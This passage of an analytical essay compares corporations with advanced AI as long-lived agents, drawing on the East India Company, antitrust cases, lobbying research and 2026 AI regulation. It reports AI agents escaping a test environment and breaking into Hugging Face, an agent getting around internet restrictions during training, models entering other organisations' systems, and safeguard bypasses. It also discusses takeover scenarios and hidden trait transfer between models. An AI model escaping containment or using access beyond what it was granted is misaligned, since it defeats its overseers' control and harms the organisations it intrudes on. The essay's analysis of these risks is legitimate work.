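The hardest case for the premise is a company that closes after ten years but has already built a technology whose effects nobody can undo. It might release an engineered organism that spreads by itself, or an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control. Bankruptcy would stop the company from acting, but it would not stop the organism or the AI system.

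A short life does reduce the danger from any one company, because it gives the company less time to make the fatal mistake. Suppose each company in a dangerous industry has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster and a half-life of ten years, which means a hazard rate of about 0.07. The chance that a given company causes the disaster before it dies is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.07) ≈ 1.4%

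But suppose the industry always has ten such companies, because a new one replaces each one that closes. The combined risk is then about 1% a year, and the chance of a disaster within a century is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. This risk is the same whether each company lasts five years or fifty.

Short corporate lives may even make the risk worse. A company that hopes to last a century has more to lose from causing harm than one that expects to close before the harm appears. The short-lived company has little reason to pay for safety, because its owners have limited liability.

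A company's effects end with the company only if they depend on somebody continuing to exercise power. For example, a company that controls a region through armed guards loses control when it can no longer pay them. Extinction outlasts the company that caused it, and so does any technology that spreads or maintains itself, including AI that kept enforcing its makers' orders after they had gone.

The leading AI developers are young companies that fit this case well. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 they told the UN Security Council that AI could be "a risk to all", in the words of an Associated Press headline.

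That month Amodei also published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

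These statements do not prove that the danger is real. The companies may gain from sounding powerful, and their 2026 warnings are less specific than the one from 2023. The companies also still had some ability to stop training. When an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training on September 20, the company ended that training run, the Press Trust of India reported.

But the companies described the risk in advance, so no one could excuse such a disaster by saying it was foreseeable only in hindsight. If they then went out of business, that would not help much, because anyone who had already copied a model could keep running it.

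## Governments as a limit on corporate power

A government can cancel a company's licence, split the company up or take over everything it owns. The reply's second premise is that people keep companies in check by refusing to deal with them. If governments have done most of the restraining instead, the premise is reassuring only as long as they are able and willing to continue.

### The East India Company

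The English East India Company came closer to being a sovereign power than any other corporation has. On December 31, 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. Her charter kept out other English merchants but not foreign ones. The Dutch soon drove the company out of much of the spice trade, and it turned to Indian cloth. Competition, often from armed rivals, was its main constraint in these years.

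In 1698 Parliament authorised a second company as a domestic competitor. As the economist Luigi Zingales recounts in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), stockholders in the old company bought enough shares in the new one to force a merger. The merged company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got the monopoly back, which was supposed to last a few years. Whenever the monopoly was about to expire, the company lobbied and paid bribes to extend it. Many Britons bought their tea from smugglers, the only source of cheaper tea.

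The company also had a private army, which won control of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. The participation constraint did not protect Bengali farmers, who owed the company tax and could not choose to deal with someone else. The company had forbidden local traders to keep reserves of rice, and after a drought in 1769 it raised its land tax. Zingales writes that more than 10 million people starved, a third of the population. Some historians think the number was far lower, though still catastrophic.

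Market pressure nearly ended the East India Company in 1772. High dividends, the cost of its army and warehouses full of unsold tea had left it unable to pay its debts, and the Bank of England would lend only part of what it asked for. But the British government taxed the company's tea and collected another £400,000 a year from it, so a collapse would have been expensive for the government. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and took a good deal of control over it in return. It capped dividends until the company repaid the loan, and named a governor-general and council to run Bengal. In 1784 it set up a board in London to supervise the company's government of India.

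Other British merchants and manufacturers wanted a share of the Asian trade, and in 1813 Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on most goods. In 1833 it ended the monopoly on tea and ordered the company to stop trading. The monopoly was originally granted for fifteen years but had lasted 233. The company continued to govern more than a hundred million people in India on Britain's behalf.

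Shareholders did well out of this arrangement. Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year until 1874, funded by Indian taxes, and then £200 for every £100 of stock. An investor with £100 of stock therefore received £620 over forty years, including £420 in dividends.

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army began a rebellion that spread across much of northern India. The next year Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown, and in 1874 it dissolved the company. Britain ruled India until 1947, so the power the company had built outlasted its rule by 89 years. This is a clear exception to the premise that a company's power disperses when the company ends, because the Crown took all of it.

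From 1773, Parliament limited the East India Company far more than the market did. But it took 85 years to go from rescuing the company to taking it over, and it acted mainly for people who could influence it. British merchants got their share of the trade, while Indians, who had no vote in Britain, remained under foreign rule. Future generations at risk from a long-run threat also have no vote, so governments may do little to protect them.

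### Standard Oil and AT&T

In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil for monopolising the oil trade. The parent company had to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. John D. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he received about a quarter of its stake in every subsidiary. The subsidiaries' share prices then rose steeply, making him far richer than before the break-up.

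These companies competed little at first and mostly kept to their old sales territories, because the same people owned them all. Ownership spread out only over the following decades, as the original shareholders sold or died. Some of the companies later merged, most famously Exxon and Mobil in 1999. Competition had already reduced Standard's share of American refining from about 90% to about 65% before the ruling, as new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere let in companies such as Gulf and Texaco.

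AT&T ran most of the American telephone system when the Justice Department sued it in 1974. Under a settlement, it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, equipment factories and laboratories.

The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. This made it easy for customers to leave AT&T, whose share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to less than half by the late 1990s. Local service remained a monopoly in most places for much longer, and the regional companies soon began to merge. One of them, SBC, eventually bought three of the others and AT&T, whose name it took. By then mobile phones and cable companies offered an alternative, so the new AT&T never controlled the country's phone service as the old one had.

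The government acted while both companies were still very profitable, so it limited their power when customers had not. But splitting a company did not disperse much power by itself, because the same owners kept all the pieces. Power dispersed fastest in long-distance service, where the government had also given customers better alternatives. The limit in the second premise worked in that market because a court had imposed the conditions for it.

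### Companies that influence their governments

Governments are a weak safeguard if companies control them. Zingales argues that a company with market power has more money to spend on politics and more reason to spend it, because it has more to lose if politicians turn against it. Favourable laws then bring it more money. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. He does not object to temporary market power. The video rental chain Blockbuster had a network of shops that no newcomer could match, but it lost that advantage when people started renting films over the internet. The circle would begin if a company in that position could get politicians to block the new technology.

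A company's influence also depends on how long it is likely to last. Officials may go easy on a firm that could hire them later, but only if they expect it to survive. Zingales notes that at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, the prospect of a future job at Citigroup was not very credible, while JPMorgan Chase looked much safer. This somewhat supports the reply because it suggests that companies with a poor outlook find it harder to gain political power.

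Zingales also points out that 69 of the 100 largest corporations and governments by revenue in 2015 were corporations. This comparison exaggerates companies' power, since a supermarket chain passes most of its revenue on to suppliers and cannot tax anyone. His historical evidence is stronger. Britain fought two wars with China to protect a trade in opium, much of which the East India Company produced in Bengal.

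Zingales's American examples show that voters and politicians can break the circle. In 1907 Congress banned corporations from giving money directly to candidates for federal office, and in 1914 it made competition law easier to enforce. In the 1930s it forced large banks and electricity groups to split up. AIER, a free-market think tank, objects that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, that governments may take control of corporations. Both happened with the East India Company, which bribed politicians for a century before the state absorbed it.

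Research on American politics finds less corporate influence than the size of the stakes might suggest. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to make politicians less favourable to the donor. In a 2009 study of 98 issues that lobbyists had worked on in Washington, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more money did not reliably win and that policy usually stayed the same. They added that existing policy may already reflect earlier victories by the rich.

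Lobbying can be worth paying for even if it rarely works. Karam Kang estimated in 2016 that energy companies' lobbying had only a very small effect on whether Congress passed a policy, but that the average return on the money was over 130%. Suppose a law is worth $1 billion to a company. Raising its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $1 million. Spending $400,000 to do that is an excellent investment, even though the law will almost certainly pass or fail for other reasons.

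The AI industry's record is mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes several defeats for technology companies that want a single national standard to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though a trade group had requested a veto.

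In other cases, the industry got what it wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some of its advanced AI chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. In Utah, a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter came from politicians, so it is only indirect evidence of corporate influence. The bill's sponsor has since unseated a state senator and plans to try again.

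These cases fit the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's 2011 argument that business wins most often on technical questions that voters ignore. If he is right, AI companies may lose influence as voters pay more attention to AI. But a company building a new technology under few rules only needs to prevent or delay new laws, and Baumgartner's finding that policy usually stays the same suggests that this is easier than getting laws passed.

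### What governments can make AI companies do

In July 2026 more than 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic responded, but their powers differed greatly.

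The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Instead, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had signed a one-page accord on September 29. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and have independent directors review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

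The accord now at least has deadlines. On December 3 the White House said the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to disclose information. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Legislators wrote these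 laws to stop companies from cheating or mistreating customers, so the laws are poorly suited to a catastrophe that harms everyone. They might still help enforce the accord. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could try the same argument against a company that publicly promised audits and did not carry them out.

The European Union has broader powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $70 billion in annual sales, 3% is $2.1 billion. A company that expects to gain far more than that might accept the fine, but losing the European market would be harder to absorb.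 In September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. On November 6 it sent the two companies more questions. A few days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

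Lawyers also dispute whether the law covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends if a model escapes from testing and affects the European market. The companies may challenge that position in court, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The dispute matters for long-run threats because a sufficiently dangerous model could do damage before anyone sells it.

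European law is clearer, and its fines are higher, for some harms that are severe but repairable. Since December 2, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026), more than twice the maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose models.

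The most forceful government action of the year came on June 12, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had done this by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic thought the order was based on a misunderstanding about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The department withdrew the order on June 30, after reviewing the models.

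This order bound a company more quickly than any break-up or parliamentary charter had. It worked partly because customers reach these models through Anthropic's own service, which the company could switch off. The order would have achieved much less against a developer that had already published its model for anyone to download. Courts can also restrain the government. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, the company sued, and a federal judge later suspended the label, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

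| Measure | What it can require | Can it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Cutting off access to a model | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Information, safety measures, withdrawal of a model | Yes, but lawyers dispute whether it covers testing |
| FTC subpoenas | Documents and testimony | Yes, for consumer protection |
| White House accord | Audits and internal controls | Not by itself |

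Stronger American laws are possible. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that a Democratic representative is rewriting a bill so that it would require audits when AI systems help build their successors. But Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and he can veto what Congress passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

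Even the power to recall a model is of little use until someone notices what the model is doing. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

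## Corporations and advanced AI compared as agents

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off two of its models and relied on Anthropic's employees to carry out the order. The reply's fifth premise is that advanced AI would not be bound by limits like this. Whether that is right depends partly on how an AI system differs as an agent from a company in which people make the decisions.

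### What a resemblance can prove

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). He accepted much of the resemblance, since companies and the imagined AIs both pursue a narrow goal and disregard whatever else people value, even when they know about it. Many people who work at Facebook know that users enjoy seeing friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that. But Chiang had used the resemblance to explain away the fear of AI. Alexander compared this to arguing that nobody will build a fusion power plant because stars already work by fusion.

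Alexander also disputed Chiang's claim that technology billionaires were projecting their own habits onto machines. The theory came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Silicon Valley took it up later. Some readers complained that Alexander gave no reason to expect AI to be dangerous, and others that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. Both complaints are fair, but it still doesn't follow from the fact that companies behave this way that AI will not.

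The same caution applies to using the analogy to argue that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than companies. Yudkowsky rejects that argument in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI reference site Arbital. He proposes instead to ask, for each ability that would make an AI dangerous, whether companies have it.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass a human one. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

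Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

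Bostrom adds that any of these kinds of mind could eventually build the others. AI developers, for example, are groups of ordinary people trying to build something faster and cleverer than themselves. This narrows the difference between what companies and AI could eventually bring about, but it does not mean that a company could control what it built.

### Work that many people can share

Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at the same time. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, when no computer program could beat a top professional. The company could hire strong players and let the best one choose the moves. It would play about as well as that person and probably lose to the world champion.

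His other example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. Kasparov won, but with difficulty. The crowd played much better than its average member, but not better than the best player in the world.

AI systems can already divide up work on a large scale, as hundreds of agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a more useful case. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software on its own. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The evidence linking the model to this increase is the timing, and some of the increase may come from people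 looking harder. Searching code is also easy to divide into separate pieces, so it is the kind of work at which companies were already superhuman.

### Speed

A company can do a great deal at once, but it cannot finish any single step faster than the person doing it. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks. People can share 90 weeks of the work equally, but the other 10 weeks consist of steps that each depend on the one before. With n people, the project takes

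10 + 90/n weeks

Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, including 10 weeks of work that can't be divided among people. Ten people would need 19 weeks, a hundred would need 10.9, and a thousand would still need just over 10. A single AI system that worked a hundred times as fast as a person would need one week, because it would also speed up the work that can't be divided.

Real companies are slower than the formula suggests, because their members have to explain things to one another. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can react as fast as anyone else, but the company acts through procedures and incentives that may have taken months or years to set up. This slowness makes companies easier to govern. Parliament took decades to bring the East India Company under control, but it still acted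 in time.

Bostrom estimates that electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons. An AI system will not necessarily think that much faster, since each thought may take a huge number of operations. But today's language models commonly write dozens of words a second, while a typist manages less than one. The models lose much of this advantage when they have to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a person's answer.

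AI systems can also keep working for a long time. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, built a test called MirrorCode in which a model works alone for weeks to recreate an existing program from scratch. Some of the programs run to tens of thousands of lines. Epoch AI reports that the best model had scored 56% by July 2026. That is impressive, but the model has a finished program to match, while a company developing a new product has no such target.

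### Quality of strategy

A company can ask many people for ideas and choose the best one. Suppose the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| People suggesting one idea each | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |

The first hundred people raise the quality by 38 points, and the next 999,900 raise it by only 35. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that managers will recognise the best idea and that people think independently, though colleagues often have the same training and make the same mistakes.

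In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts watching at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. If someone on a committee of professionals had suggested it, the committee would almost certainly have voted it down. So within six years of Yudkowsky's imagined match, a company could beat the world's best Go players, but only by building a program that played better than its staff.

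Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He observes, without measuring it, that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors could see the mistake. But Go has exact rules, and a program can practise it millions of times, which nobody can do with a merger or an election. AI has beaten the best humans at some strategy games, but the claim that it will outwit whole companies and governments is still a prediction.

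### Self-improvement

Companies can hire better people and buy them better computers, but they cannot redesign their employees' brains. In Yudkowsky's view, they show little interest even in the improvements they could make. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. He suggests the results may embarrass overconfident managers. An AI, by contrast, could improve its own algorithms, and the improved version might then be better at finding further improvements.

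Whether this process accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If the first round adds 10 points of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each round adds 10% more than the one before, the gains keep growing until something, such as a shortage of computer chips, stops them.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that important advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. Another, who worked on graphene, said each experiment worth publishing was much harder than the last. If easy discoveries run out, a brilliant machine may face diminishing returns too. But the first reader's estimate is weak evidence, because it comes from lists of significant advances, which hold a limited number of entries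 no matter how many scientists are working.

Progress in AI has been fast but steady. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This does not look like runaway self-improvement, but a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed gain in capability, so the models' abilities could be accelerating even though the score is not.

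Individual models also seem to learn little from practice. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and by July 2026 had found little evidence that they improved with experience. Amodei's claim that AI systems are starting to help build better successors may still be true, but it describes developers using AI in their research rather than a machine rewriting itself.

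### Shared goals and the power to refuse

A company's members have interests of their own. Yudkowsky imagines a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. Most of the profit would go to shareholders, while the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison, so they would have a strong reason not to do it. Executives also pass up profitable but illegal schemes because the law can punish them personally.

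Copies of an AI system could be more united than a corporation's employees, because they would all start with the same goals. But copies of the same model don't necessarily share a plan. Today one copy may help a tenant write to a landlord while another helps the landlord reply. The attack on Hugging Face shows that large numbers of AI agents can join in something their developer did not want, but one incident is not evidence of a lasting common aim.

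People inside a company can also refuse to cooperate. Yudkowsky notes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might object to being turned into paperclips. A company that set out to kill everyone would need help from people it was going to kill, while an AI that could do all the work itself would not need human help.

This protects outsiders much less than it protects employees. Abir's armed guards took hostages, soldiers of the Dutch East India Company depopulated the Banda Islands, and tobacco companies still have plenty of employees. In each case, most of the harm fell on people outside the company. *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) asks whether the modern corporation is already an autonomous system despite the humans in it. Runciman argues that modern states and corporations can work regardless of who their members are, which is a reason to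 think so.

Runciman applies this to nuclear war in a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (Lewis and Runciman, 2023, *Lewis-Runciman transcript*). He argues that the mad leader people imagine starting such a war could do so only because a state has built a vast organisation to carry out the order. Many of the people in it do routine jobs and never face a clear choice about whether the world should end.

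People are also less likely to refuse when the danger is uncertain. An engineer who thinks her employer's product has a 1% chance of causing human extinction may stay because the pay is good, or because she expects a competitor to build it anyway. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction and kept building more capable AI.

Employees who do use their power may not use it in favour of caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman, a chief executive it no longer trusted. Almost all the staff overrode the board by threatening to leave, and he was back within five days.

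The need for human cooperation is therefore a safeguard against a company that openly tries to destroy humanity. It is weaker against an accident, and weaker still against a gradual loss of control, because employees might willingly hand over decisions to machines one at a time if each handover saved time and money.

### Rivals of equal strength

Every company has to deal with other companies, governments and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Yudkowsky argues that an advanced AI might not face rivals that think as fast as it does. If the leading AI project were two months ahead of the next one, and its system began to think a thousand times as fast as a person, the system could do about 167 years' worth of thinking before the rival project caught up. He suggests it might use this lead to design organisms or tiny machines that nobody could resist.

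This prediction has several uncertain steps. Thinking faster does not make cells grow faster or factories get built sooner. Yudkowsky's example of a decisive breakthrough was an AI that could "crack protein folding", the problem of how a protein takes its shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020. It helped biologists greatly, but it gave nobody power over everyone else. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that forecasts of this kind often assume very capable AI without seriously analysing how hard the technology would be to build.

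So far the leading AI developers have close competitors. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. This looks more like an ordinary industry than a single AI system that no one can match. But a four-month gap would matter much more if AI systems began to do years of research in that time. Competition between developers also does not guarantee that their AI systems would restrain one another, since the systems might find it easier to cooperate.

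The table separates what people have already observed in AI from what they only predict.

| Property | Company staffed by people | AI systems in 2026 | Predicted for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing work | Superhuman when tasks divide easily | Hundreds of agents can work at once | Near-perfect coordination between copies |
| Speed | No step is faster than the person doing it | Much faster at writing and coding | Much faster at almost all thinking |
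| Strategy | About as good as its best decision-makers | Superhuman in some games | Plans that no human would think of |
| Self-improvement | Slow | Developers say AI helps build its successors, but it learns little from practice | Systems that redesign themselves |
| Unity | Members have conflicting interests | Copies share a model but serve different users | Copies share one aim |
| Human refusal | Harmful plans need people's help | Developers can still stop a system they control | No human help needed |
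| Rivals | Many | Several, usually months behind | Possibly none |

AI systems already work fast and can run as many copies. The differences from corporations that would matter most for a permanent loss of control, such as a shared aim and independence from human help, are still mostly predictions. But the premise is about advanced AI, so a weakness in today's systems refutes it only if there is reason to think the weakness will last.

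### How long an AI model lasts

AI models lose their position much faster than companies do, although the reply contrasts short-lived companies with an AI that has no natural lifespan. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. Epoch AI found that 17 other models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

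A seven-week lead is roughly an eightieth of the half-life of a listed company, but the comparison is unfair because a model can stay in use after losing first place. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in ChatGPT until April 2025, more than two years after its release, and developers could still pay to use it after that. Some of the changes in first place were also too small to be statistically significant, so the true leads were probably somewhat longer. Even so, some of the largest industrial companies of 1912 were still near the top of their ranking in 1995.

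Few people who worry about AI would accept that short lives make AI models safer than companies, because each leading model lost its place to a more capable one, often from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months, although neither model held it for four.

### What has to persist

A threat can outlast any one agent if its copies, abilities or goals survive, or if something keeps producing successors.

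An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. These are stored in files, so a retired model can run again if somebody has kept the files. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But survival alone doesn't give an old model power, because it still needs chips, electricity and somebody to run it, and it becomes weaker relative to newer models every year.

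A model's abilities survive a shutdown more easily than the model itself, because researchers publish their methods and take what they know to new employers. If openly available models continue to trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, a government that shut down the best closed model would soon see one about as capable released for download. For a danger such as helping someone design a weapon, it matters little which model provides the help.

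A permanent loss of control would also require whatever was in control to keep pursuing similar ends. Frequent replacement might make this less likely, since a goal can change each time one system replaces another. If a new model took over every seven weeks, there would be about 745 handovers in a century. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the original goal, the chance of the goal surviving the century would be 0.99^745, or less than 0.1%. At 99.99% per handover, it would be about 93%. Frequent replacement therefore offers some protection when successors differ from their predecessors, but hardly any when they are nearly exact copies.

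Companies pass on their particular aims imperfectly, as American Can's move from cans to finance showed. AI systems might pass theirs on more reliably, even by accident. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a preference for owls, although the lists contained no words. The preference transferred only when both models had started from the same original model. The experiment shows that a model can pass on a trait without anyone noticing, though a preference for owls is very different from a plan to keep power.

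The conditions that produce successors may matter most. New companies appear because the law makes them easy to set up and investors expect a profit, so when one company closes, the next can still seek profit in the same way. Runciman told Lewis that states and corporations "live longer than human beings". That is true of the corporate form, but not of the typical listed company.

Companies still build the successors to AI models. People at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors decide what the next model learns from and when to release it, which gives them a chance to correct its goals. They would lose that chance if an AI system could train its own successor and keep people from interfering. Until then, an AI model depends on a company for its computers and its successor, and if the company fails, a buyer can acquire the model's weights with the company's other assets.

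## Companies run by AI

An AI model that depends on a company for its computers might one day run that company. In an automated firm, AI systems would do nearly all the work, including management, and the firm would still have a corporation's legal power to own property and make contracts. The reply relies on two limits on companies, their short lives and their need to offer people something of value. If automation removed both, companies would become much more like the dangerous AI described in the reply.

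### Why the best companies do not take over every industry

Some companies stay far more efficient than their competitors for years. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the best of them don't multiply until their descendants run everything, as the fittest bacteria would. He answers that evolution needs replication as well as variation and selection. Companies vary, and the weaker ones fail, but companies are made of people, who can't be copied. A new division has different people, so it may lack whatever made the parent company good.

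Branwen thinks companies also fail to replicate themselves over time. In his account, a company becomes sluggish as its founders and early employees leave, until a shock or a younger competitor puts it out of business. This account fits poorly with the evidence that a listed company's chance of dying hardly depends on its age. But his point about copying could be right even if companies do not age.

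Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Competition between companies produces evolution only if new companies inherit the traits of old ones, and much of a company's character comes from a few senior people who cannot divide in two. A formula that animal breeders use shows how much this matters:

gain per generation = h × S

Here S is how far the companies that leave successors exceed the average, and h is the share of that advantage that the successors inherit. Suppose the average productivity score starts at 100, and in each generation the companies that leave successors score 10 points above average. If successors inherit a tenth of the advantage, the average rises by 1 point per generation and reaches 110 after ten generations. If they inherit nine-tenths, it reaches 190.

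The true value of h for companies is not zero. In *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018), the software developer David MacIver argues that company cultures reproduce, because people take them to other companies they join or found. Burger chains also copy their kitchens and manuals thousands of times, although this works best when customers want every branch to be the same.

An experiment in India gives some idea of how well management methods spread. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave textile plants free consultants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. When researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices, often after a manager had left. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. This supports a weaker version of Branwen's claim, in which companies pass on what they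 know but lose much of it in the process.

### A company that can copy its staff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that automation would remove this obstacle. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company that can make as many copies of its best engineer, with all her experience, as its computer chips can run. If training an AI expert costs $100 million and the company runs 10,000 copies, the training costs $10,000 per copy.

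The company could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, so that the same mind would check every product and handle every negotiation. The central AI could then absorb what each copy had learned. If the company did well, it could set up a copy of itself in a different industry, which Branwen thinks human companies cannot do.

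Patel gives only a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He is reasoning from the properties of software, since nobody has observed such a company. He also passes over a disadvantage of copying. If the chief executive misjudges a market, 30,000 managers with the same mind will probably misjudge it too, whereas in a human company somebody might object.

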